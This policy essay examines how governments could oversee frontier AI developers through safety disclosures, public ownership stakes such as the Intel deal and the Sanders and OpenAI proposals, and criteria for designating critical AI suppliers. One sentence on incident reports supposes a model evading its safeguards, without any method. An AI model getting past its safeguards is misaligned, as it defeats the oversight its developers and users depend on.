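Published safety frameworks are the easiest source to get, and anyone can compare one with what the company later does. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. However, SB 53 sets no specific standards for these disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis. A vague framework is therefore harder to break than a precise one. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it.

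The public learns much less from incident reports, which California exempts from its public records law. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names, but the law covers so few developers that officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep readers from guessing which one was involved. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help someone repeat it. A short public notice that an incident happened at a named company would carry little of that risk.

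Under the White House accord, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so they may act on unfavorable findings, but the accord does not let hospitals or schools read them.

Developers sometimes disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan's disclosure about training compute gave lawmakers important information about their own thresholds that they had no routine way to get.

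Selling shares to the public would force a company to reveal more about its finances. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in July 2026 and considering stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since filed a prospectus. A listed company must publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business. It must also generally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important.

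To protect investors, US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. This shows how much an AI developer needs that customer, but it doesn't identify the customers that rely on the developer's model. A rural hospital that provides a millionth of the revenue would not appear, even if it could not run its emergency department without the model.

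None of these laws requires a developer to identify the customers that could not cope without it, and the developer may not know who they are. When a hospital buys software from a company that uses Claude, Anthropic may see only the software company's account. Customers are better placed to supply this information, and European banks already do so in the registers of technology contracts they keep for financial supervisors.

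## Government ownership stakes in AI companies

Laws on safety frameworks and incident reports leave AI developers under private ownership. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each suggested that the American public should own part of these companies. The US government had set a precedent in August 2025, when it became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel.

### How Intel's grants became shares

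The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies grants to build chip factories in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion under the Act. The government had promised it another $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, describes how money the government had promised Intel became an investment. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department, a 9.9 percent stake. About 275 million shares were for the CHIPS Act money. The rest went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrived. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price. Intel had originally expected to get the money without giving up any shares.

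Intel announced that the Commerce Department's stake came with no board seat and no special right to information. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, but it may vote freely on anything that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, shortly before the deal, but the department could not use its shares to vote out directors who supported Tan.

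One term of the government's deal with Intel protects the supply of chips. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent, the government may buy about 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each. This discourages a sale, because cheap new shares would reduce the value of everyone else's. But the deal also released Intel from most of its obligations under the original CHIPS grant agreement, so the government gave up some of its contractual power over how Intel used the grant money.

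The US government's investment in Intel has been very profitable on paper. The stake was worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Intel's shares later fell 37 percent from their June peak, but in late August they were still far above the price the government paid.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026 to undo the deal, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. He argues that the CHIPS Act does not let the government demand shares in exchange for grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's directors asked the court to dismiss the case. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) explains that a ruling for Paisner would also cast doubt on other stakes that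 the Commerce Department bought with CHIPS Act money.

### The three proposals of 2026

The bill Sanders introduced on June 18 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, mentions voting shares but not board seats. Sanders has said he also wants board seats, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026).

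The summary calls the companies it would tax "systemically important", but the test is $200 million a year in revenue from AI. A company could pass that test even if all its customers could replace it in a day.

OpenAI's idea is much milder. In April it proposed a public wealth fund, a pool of investments the state would hold for its citizens. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to The Decoder, the talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual".

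Trump has not published a plan. In June he told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making it their partner. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* says that in his version, companies would give up stakes voluntarily and the government would get a direct cut.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's idea | Trump's "partnership" |
|---|---|---|---|
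| Size of the stake | 50% | About 5% | Not announced |
| Who would contribute | Companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue | All leading US developers | Companies that agree to it |
| Government's votes | Half, plus board seats | Not announced | Not announced |
| Use of the money | Payments to the public, healthcare, education and housing | Dividends or investment accounts for the public | Possibly dividends for the public |
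| Legal route | A new tax law | Probably an act of Congress | Unclear |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not law | No announced deal | No announced deal with an AI developer |

The Intel deal does little to show how the government could legally acquire stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Intel was waiting for grants that the government could turn into shares, while the two AI companies had no comparable grants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former Pentagon official, counts about 30 government deals with companies but says Congress has clearly authorised only a handful of agencies to buy equity. Sanders's bill avoids this problem by using the tax system, though companies would probably argue in court that taking half their stock was a seizure of property requiring compensation.

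Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump remained interested in government shareholdings. On December 1, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reported that he was considering one in Nvidia.

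### Sharing profits, controlling decisions and assuring supply

A government might want to own part of an AI developer to share its profits, control its decisions, or keep its service available. A small stake without votes helps only with sharing profits.

If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI in non-voting shares, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, Tom's Hardware calculated in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If the fund holding the shares paid out 5 percent of that value each year, every American would get about $6. If OpenAI decided to retire a model that hospitals relied on, the government would have no vote on the decision, and even voting shares would give it only 5 percent of the vote. If an attack took the model offline, the shares would not give the hospitals a backup. A contract that guaranteed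 notice and a backup would help in both cases, and the government would not need to own shares to sign one.

Sanders's stake would give the public real control. Half the votes could block most shareholder resolutions, and would usually be enough to choose the directors because many other shareholders do not vote. At Intel's annual meeting in May 2026, for example, 79 percent of shares were represented (Intel 2026). But shareholders rarely vote on product releases, so the commission would have to work through directors, who normally owe duties to the company and all its shareholders. A law against releasing certain dangerous models would be more direct and could also cover developers too small for the tax.

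Control and profit-sharing can also conflict. Sanders's fund would pay out 5 percent of its value every year, or more than $1,000 per person according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Young AI companies usually pay no dividends, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites OpenAI's forecast of a $14 billion loss for 2026. The fund would therefore probably have to sell shares to make the payments, and each sale would reduce its voting power. The $7 trillion estimate also depends on many companies besides OpenAI, since half of OpenAI was worth only $426 billion in March.

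If the aim is only to share profits, a tax may be simpler. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits. On a taxable profit of $10 billion, it would collect $2.1 billion, while a 5 percent stake would entitle the public to $395 million of the remaining $7.9 billion. But shares can gain value long before a company makes a profit. They can also lose value, though a fund that received its shares for free would not lose public money.

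### When the regulator owns shares

The report of OpenAI's offer appeared on July 2, 2026, while the company was still waiting to release Sol to the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that owning shares would give the government a financial interest in whether it limits a release.

Suppose the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI when officials found a serious flaw in Sol. If delaying the model for three months cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That is small compared with the federal budget, and officials would lose none of their own money. But politicians like to take credit for successful investments. Trump, for example, said he "should be a stockbroker" when pointing to the Intel deal.

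The conflict would be worse if the government owned shares in only one developer. If that developer were OpenAI, for example, shutting down Anthropic's Fable 5, as the Commerce Department did in June, could raise the value of the government's shares. The Pentagon would have a similar conflict when choosing between the two companies' models, since a large contract for OpenAI would benefit the government as a shareholder. Even if the choice was sound, Anthropic would have reason to doubt it. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman proposed, would remove most of this favouritism, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient with the whole group and to protect it from start-ups and free open-weight models.

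A shareholder that is also a regulator can put pressure on a company as well as protect it. In August 2026 Intel's chief executive called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Companies often consult large investors about such sales, but Lutnick's department also decides which chips companies may export, so Intel had more reason than usual to want his approval. If the department also owned shares in an AI developer whose models it tests, the developer might treat its requests as orders, even if the shares carried no votes.

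Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, warned against any arrangement that makes the government less willing to impose safety rules because they could reduce the value of its shares (The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a detailed set of safeguards:

- a separate public fund would hold the shares, instead of a ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI;
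- the fund would have limited votes or none, and any board seats would go to independent people with a narrow financial task;
- officials could not use the shares to influence what a model says;
- the company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law;
- public contracts would stay open to competitors, with records that auditors can check;
- the government would not promise to rescue the company.

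These rules would deal with most of the formal conflict. They would do less about a phone call like Tan's, because the officials who regulate a company would still know that the public owned part of it. Publishing all contacts between the company and senior officials would help. Letting the fund invest in the whole stock market would also help, because one developer's setback would then hardly affect the fund, but the public would gain less from any AI boom.

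### From reporting duties to nationalisation

Governments have many ways to influence a company without owning it, and some of them give more control than a small shareholding does.

| Measure | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about risks and incidents | California's SB 53 |
| Continuity terms | Continued service while a customer switches | EU rules for banks' technology contracts |
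| Priority access | The government's orders come first | The Defense Production Act |
| Golden share | A veto over a few listed decisions | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Small passive stake | Part of any gain in value | Intel, 2025 |
| Controlling stake | The power to choose directors | General Motors, 2009 |
| Full nationalisation | Complete ownership, including any losses | Britain's coal mines, 1947 |

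The US Treasury took about 60 percent of General Motors in a rescue during the financial crisis and sold the last of its shares in 2013. The government invested in Intel, by contrast, to strengthen the company, and it set no date for selling.

Nationalising a frontier developer would be much harder. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which for OpenAI could have meant more than $800 billion in 2026. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it, even though he feared a strike would cut off supplies during the Korean War.

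The purchase would include the model files and contracts, but researchers could still resign. If they did, the government would have a model that worked for the time being but fell further behind the frontier each month. This might be enough to keep a hospital service running, but it would not help much in an arms race in cyber weapons.

### How China steers private developers

China's leading AI developers include private companies, but the state has more ways to direct them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that held licences for some of the company's Chinese apps. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The US government owns a much larger percentage of Intel but has no seat on its board, so the size of a shareholding doesn't reliably indicate how much power it brings.

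Chinese local governments have invested in developers such as Zhipu, but most of the Chinese government's influence over AI companies does not depend on owning shares. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The rules also require the chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". In 2025, regulators reportedly pressed technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, even though the companies wanted them.

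The US government has moved a little toward China's approach by informally asking developers to delay models and by taking stakes in favoured firms. The largest remaining difference is that an American company can refuse and take the government to court. Anthropic did both and won in California, though it lost in Washington. A Chinese developer that publicly defied the military would have little hope of winning in court. Partial state ownership could narrow this difference if it made American companies less willing to sue.

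### The arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's shared knowledge, including books, videos and conversations, so the public should share the gains and be able to slow the technology down. This is a good reason for the public to get something back, but it does not explain why the right amount is half or why a federal commission should have the votes. The stronger reason for the government to hold voting shares is that a few executives now make decisions that could affect everyone's work and safety, and voters cannot remove them.

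Public ownership could also spread the gains from AI more evenly. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, taxes on wages will bring in less money just as more people need help. A public fund that held shares in AI companies would gain when they did, and it could make payments to people who own no shares. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) says that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

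The former Pentagon official also argues that private investors may neglect a costly industry that national defence needs, and that government investment can help rebuild it. This kind of neglect occurred when the United States lost its lead in rare-earth magnets and came to depend on China. The argument works for magnets and perhaps for chip factories, but much less well for AI developers, which have raised enormous sums from private investors.

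In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, which includes small stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that people discover which technologies work through competition, and that a government with a stake would end up choosing the winners. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against a commission with half the votes in every large developer, because the same seven people could influence companies that are supposed to compete. It is weaker against a small non-voting fund, though Intel's call to Lutnick suggests that a passive stake may not stay entirely passive.

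David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about political power. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. A government that controlled the main AI systems could use them to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. The First Amendment would limit some of this in the United States, but court cases take years, and users may not notice that a model has started leaving out information.

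Powers that one administration creates pass to the next. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use government shareholdings for their own goals after the 2028 election. Supporters of a public stake should ask whether they would accept their opponents holding the same voting rights. A fund that could only collect dividends and sell shares would be much easier to accept under opponents' control than Sanders's commission, but it would give the public no say in which models a developer releases.

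## The criteria compared and applied

Senator Sanders's ownership bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would label any company "systemically important" if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company that makes AI-controlled warehouse robots could therefore qualify. US financial regulators use a similar phrase but a very different test, which is whether a company's collapse could damage the whole economy.

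### The tests side by side

The last row of this table is Sanders's proposal. Governments already use the other tests.

| Test | What it measures | Who decides | How a company can object | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure sector | Harm if its systems stopped working | The president | No set procedure | Mostly help, with some incident reporting to come |
| CISA's list of about 100 companies | Importance, and foreign hackers' interest | CISA | No public procedure | Talks about security |
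| US supply-chain risk designation | Risk that a supplier will subvert a system | The head of the department that buys the product | Federal court | Exclusion from contracts |
| US systemic designation | Harm to financial stability from a financial company | FSOC, by a two-thirds vote | A hearing, then federal court | Federal Reserve supervision and a living will |
| EU critical supplier to finance | Importance, reach and difficulty of replacement | EU financial supervisors | Written reply, then EU courts | Inspections and recommendations |
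| UK critical third party | Harm to financial stability if its services failed | The Treasury | Written objections, then judicial review | Resilience rules, tests and incident reports |
| US public utility | Public need, and customers' lack of choice | Legislatures and regulators | Courts | A duty to serve, fair terms and sometimes price limits |
| State laws on frontier developers | Training compute and revenue | Thresholds in the law | Court, if the state seeks a fine | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
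| EU systemic-risk model | The model's abilities, usually presumed from compute | A threshold or the European Commission | Arguments to the Commission, then EU courts | Testing, security and incident reports |
| Sanders's ownership bill | AI revenue | A threshold | Probably court | Half the company's stock goes to a public fund |

The tests for critical infrastructure and for suppliers to finance both mainly assess how much harm would follow if a service stopped. Neither needs a special version for AI. Shelby points out that the methods banks use to study their suppliers, such as checking for substitutes, work the same way for an AI model, a database or a payment network.

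The laws on frontier models instead measure, loosely, how dangerous a model's capabilities are. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the EU rules, observes that the EU definition covers any model among the most advanced, even one with safeguards so good that it poses no systemic risk.

A company can pass one test and fail a similar one. Amazon's cloud business is a critical third party in Britain because many financial firms rely on it. FSOC, the council of US financial regulators, could not designate it, because its power to designate covers only financial companies. For the same reason, FSOC could not designate OpenAI, although OpenAI is a large frontier developer under California law.

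### Six questions about a developer

A regulator could learn more from six questions than from any one of these tests:

- How essential is the activity that the developer's model supports?
- How many users depend on the developer, as opposed to merely using its product?
- How fast can they switch to something that works?
- How far would one failure spread?
- How much discretion does the developer have over who gets access?
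- How much public money would be at risk if the company failed?

The questions about importance, users, switching and spread measure functional centrality. The question about access concerns power, which a company can have even if its service never fails.

It makes sense to start with the activity the AI supports. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) notes that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI control system fails at a water utility, the pipes might run dry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses a broader checklist, counting a system as infrastructure when it combines several features, including large investments, large computing facilities and organisations that depend on it. This checklist suits a national data centre programme, but it would miss a small company that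 one ministry could not do without.

Three imaginary developers illustrate the criteria. A chatbot company has 300 million users, three close competitors and $20 billion in government-guaranteed data centre loans. A defence firm with 60 employees makes the only model cleared to translate intercepted messages on a classified network. A third developer sells its model to the companies that make record systems for 3,000 hospitals. Those systems use the model to write notes and flag urgent test results, and most of the hospitals have never heard of the developer.

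| | Chatbot company | Defence firm | Hospital supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the activity | Low for most users | High | Low for notes, high for urgent results |
| Who depends on it | A small share of its users | A few hundred analysts | Up to 3,000 hospitals |
| Time to switch | Minutes for most | Perhaps 18 months | Days to months |
| Spread of a failure | Wide but mostly mild | One task | Wide and possibly serious |
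| Discretion over access | Little | Considerable | Considerable |
| Public money at risk | Up to $20 billion | Little | Little |

The chatbot company is by far the largest of the three and the easiest to replace. Most of its users plan holidays, draft emails or ask for help with homework, and a competitor's chatbot can do all of this. Some might have to wait hours or days if everyone moved at once. Users the company bans can go elsewhere, so its bans have little force. The serious concern is the $20 billion, and it arises only because the government chose to guarantee the loans.

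The defence firm would fall below almost any threshold for revenue, users or compute. But the military cannot quickly replace it, since a new model would have to pass military tests and a new supplier might need a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months. A competitor that already had clearance could be ready sooner. The military runs its own copy of the model, so if the firm closed, translation would continue but get worse over the following months as the people under surveillance changed their slang and code words. The firm has discretion over whether to supply new versions and which new uses to allow. A failure would affect hardly anyone outside the analysts' unit, although a missed message could still lead to deaths.

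The hospitals cannot replace their supplier, because they did not choose it, but the record-system companies can. A company that had already tested a second model might switch in days, while one that had not might need months, or longer if a regulator had to review the new version. The supplier could also refuse to serve one of these companies, and the hospitals would have no contract with the supplier under which to complain.

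A hospital might never notice the worst kind of failure. Suppose each of the 3,000 hospitals has 10 urgent results a day and a faulty update makes the model miss one more in every hundred. That is 300 extra missed results a day across the country, but only one every ten days at each hospital, where staff would probably put it down to bad luck.

### Duties that fit the reasons

Slow switching is a reason for a continuity plan. The defence firm should have to keep supplying and updating its model on the existing terms while the military prepares a replacement, and to leave a copy of its code and training records with a third party in case the firm goes bankrupt. The military should also pay to test a second model now, so that it would need much less notice later. Pendleton and colleagues want measures of this kind in place before AI is so deeply built into critical systems that changing course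 becomes too expensive. They draw a comparison with utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

If a failure would spread widely, the developer should have to report incidents and test its updates. In the hospital example, a national reporting system could pick up 300 missed results a day when no single hospital could. The supplier could also try each update at 30 hospitals for a month before sending it to the other 2,970. If the fault in the example were present throughout that trial, about 90 extra results would be missed instead of about 9,000. Those 90 would be hard to tell apart from the usual errors, so someone would still have to compare the model's work with a radiologist's to spot them.

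Regulators would first have to find out that the supplier existed. From March 18, 2027, new rules will require British financial firms to report operational incidents and their outside suppliers. HSF Kramer expects these reports to help regulators identify suppliers for designation (*HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*). A similar rule for health could require record-system companies to say whose models they use.

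A developer's discretion over who gets access to its model is a reason for having published rules and a way to appeal. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests how a developer might choose which defenders get a powerful cybersecurity model. An applicant would first have to show that it was secure, met legal requirements and was able to use the model. The developer would then consider how many businesses, governments and critical industries relied on the applicant for security, and how much damage could spread from it to others. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for broadly similar reasons.

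An appeal can be simple. Someone who took no part in the original decision could review it within two weeks, and the developer could withhold access to a dangerous model until then. This duty matters most when no equivalent model is available elsewhere, as with Mythos Preview in its first months. The chatbot company could easily publish its rules too, but a banned user who can choose from three other chatbots has little need for a formal appeal.

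Public financial exposure is the reason for a wind-down plan. The chatbot company's plan would focus on selling its assets and repaying the guaranteed loans, since most customers could switch to a competitor without help. The think tank New Consensus would go further and turn failed AI providers into public research utilities, partly to stop foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists from buying their technology cheaply. That might make sense for a company if hospitals relied on its model and could not replace it. For the chatbot company, it would leave the government running a service that three competitors already provided.

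Sanders's bill bars the use of its fund to rescue an insolvent AI company. The rule is sensible, but it covers only that fund, and Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. A loan guarantee made years before anyone debates a bailout can also commit the government to paying.

None of the six questions covers capability risk, so dangerous models need separate tests and limits.

### Why a single label would misfire

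Suppose Congress put all these duties under one heading and applied them to every "strategic AI company". The chatbot company would have to keep old models running for people who could switch to another service in minutes. The defence firm would have to publish access rules that might reveal classified work, and its 60 employees would have to write a wind-down plan meant for a company with billions in debts. If Congress exempted small firms based on revenue or user numbers, the defence firm would escape the continuity plan, the one duty it should have. The hospital supplier might escape it too, because on paper it has only a handful of customers.

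It also matters whether a label covers a whole company or only some of its services. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic applied to all the company's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Britain also designates companies, but under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) the government tells each company which of its services it considers critical, and regulators review that list periodically. Regulators can then closely supervise a developer's fraud-detection service for banks without also regulating its holiday planner.

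A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment argues for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as US law regulates insurers and financial firms, because individual models and their uses change too fast to regulate well. This argument is persuasive for risks that arise inside the developer, such as poor security around an unreleased model, but less so for dependence, which differs from one service to the next.

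Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that borrowed categories have already made AI policy incoherent, and they cite cryptocurrency as a warning. US authorities treat digital assets as property for tax purposes, as commodities under one regulator's rules and as securities when they meet a further test. But several labels can work if each has its own purpose. A taxpayer needs to know how tax law classifies Bitcoin, but doesn't need every other law to classify it the same way. A label causes trouble when an official uses it for a purpose it wasn't made for. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this when it used a law against sabotage on a supplier it distrusted.

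### Whether designation entrenches the firms it names

A designated company has to spend money on compliance, but it may benefit if customers take the label as a seal of approval or lenders expect a rescue. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI developers have a strategic interest in trading on the prospect of being too big to fail, and that their lobbying sometimes aims at rules that keep competitors out.

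American aviation shows how severely regulation can restrict competition. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none. New airlines entered the market after Congress deregulated it in 1978. None of the duties proposed above would give a regulator the board's power to keep competitors out.

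A label can also protect established companies without a formal ban on new ones. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise certain credit rating agencies, and other rules then required investors to use ratings from a recognised agency. The commission did not publish clear criteria for recognition. By the end of 2002, after a series of mergers, only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were still recognised. In 2006 Congress created an open registration process with published criteria. This helped more agencies get the label, but it came too late to help them win many customers, and the same three still issue more than 90 percent of ratings.

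The responses of GE Capital's parent and MetLife suggest that they saw designation as a burden rather than an advantage. After the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated GE Capital as systemically important in 2013, its parent, General Electric, sold most of the business, partly to escape the extra supervision. GE Capital's assets had fallen by more than half by the time FSOC removed the designation in 2016. MetLife went to court to escape the same designation.

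These histories suggest that entrenchment depends on what comes with the label. A label that customers must look for, or that newcomers need before they can trade, protects companies that already have it. One that brings only costs and inspections is more likely to make a company shrink. The British and EU supplier regimes are closer to the second kind, though they are too new to have produced much evidence. The UK Treasury has said that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, according to HSF Kramer, but a cautious bank may still prefer a supplier that the Bank of England inspects.

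Rules for frontier developers also carry some risk of entrenching the leading developers. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Complying with them costs OpenAI and Anthropic little, so the rules are unlikely to slow them down, but a competitor that grows past the threshold has to build the same compliance staff from scratch. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry-funded regulator, to which developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. A month's delay could be serious for a start-up with six months of cash left, though only a nuisance for Google.

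The best protection against entrenchment is to make a developer's duties grow with others' dependence on it, so that newcomers have few. Governments should also avoid attaching guarantees, purchasing preferences or licences to the strategic infrastructure label. Continuity plans can even reduce entrenchment, because customers can leave more easily if they can move their data and have tested a second supplier.

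### Whether officials could use it against firms they dislike

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this danger is real. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that the company called its designation "unprecedented" and said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic also argued that the principles at stake affected every federal contractor whose views the government disliked. The courts have split over the designations, but even a company that wins every case can lose customers while it waits for the rulings.

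An older example comes from broadcasting. In 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon said privately that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Soon afterwards, groups that included some of his supporters challenged the licences of two of its stations in Florida. The long and expensive legal fight hurt the company even though it kept both licences.

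A strict test can protect companies from this sort of pressure, but it can also protect dangerous ones. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, opposes FSOC's plan to raise the bar for designation because the plan would make risky firms harder to designate. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who supports the plan, told FSOC's meeting that he had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, according to American Banker. His past work does not make him wrong, but it shows how much can depend on who holds the office.

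Better procedures can limit abuse without making the test so strict that no company meets it. The easiest is to publish the criteria. Officials who have to explain how a company meets published criteria will find it harder to designate one for criticising the president. The list of designated companies may sometimes have to stay secret, since naming the defence firm would tell foreign spies where to look, but the criteria can still be public. They are weaker if each new administration can rewrite them, as FSOC's members have done three times since 2019, counting the current proposal. Congress could write the main ones into law.

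Separating the people who recommend a designation from those who make it also helps. The UK Treasury generally waits for a recommendation from financial regulators, then gives the company about three months to respond in writing. The decision is public. However, the Treasury can designate a company without a recommendation, and Parliament neither debates nor approves the decision. A minister who wanted to pressure a supplier would therefore face fewer obstacles than the usual procedure suggests.

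Periodic review gives a company a way off the list. US law requires FSOC to reconsider each designation at least once a year and to remove any company that no longer meets the test. British regulators regularly assess their list and can recommend removals. But each review also gives officials another chance to threaten a company, as the Post's licence renewals did. This would be harder for them if the dates and the evidence were fixed in advance, and if a designation expired unless they renewed it and gave reasons.

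Review should also look for companies that should have been designated but weren't. FSOC's designations committee had long been idle, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. CIGFO's auditors accepted that other committees were watching for risks and suggested dropping the requirement. That is reasonable for finance, where regulators already collect a lot of data. Nobody collects comparable data on AI suppliers, so a committee that waited for a candidate might never hear of the company inside the hospitals' record systems.

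An appeal within the department that made the designation is a weaker check than it appears. The Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic during the court case and upheld it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. An independent court is a better check, but it is slow. A company that FSOC designates has 30 days to sue, and the court asks only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, which gives officials wide discretion. MetLife still won under that standard, about 15 months after its designation.

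A fifteen-month wait is tolerable when the label means inspections and extra paperwork, but it could put the company out of business if customers must leave. Before excluding a supplier, an official should therefore have to give it the evidence and a hearing, except in a real emergency, and a court should be able to suspend the exclusion while it decides. For a duty such as reporting incidents, the company can comply in the meantime and lose little if it later wins.
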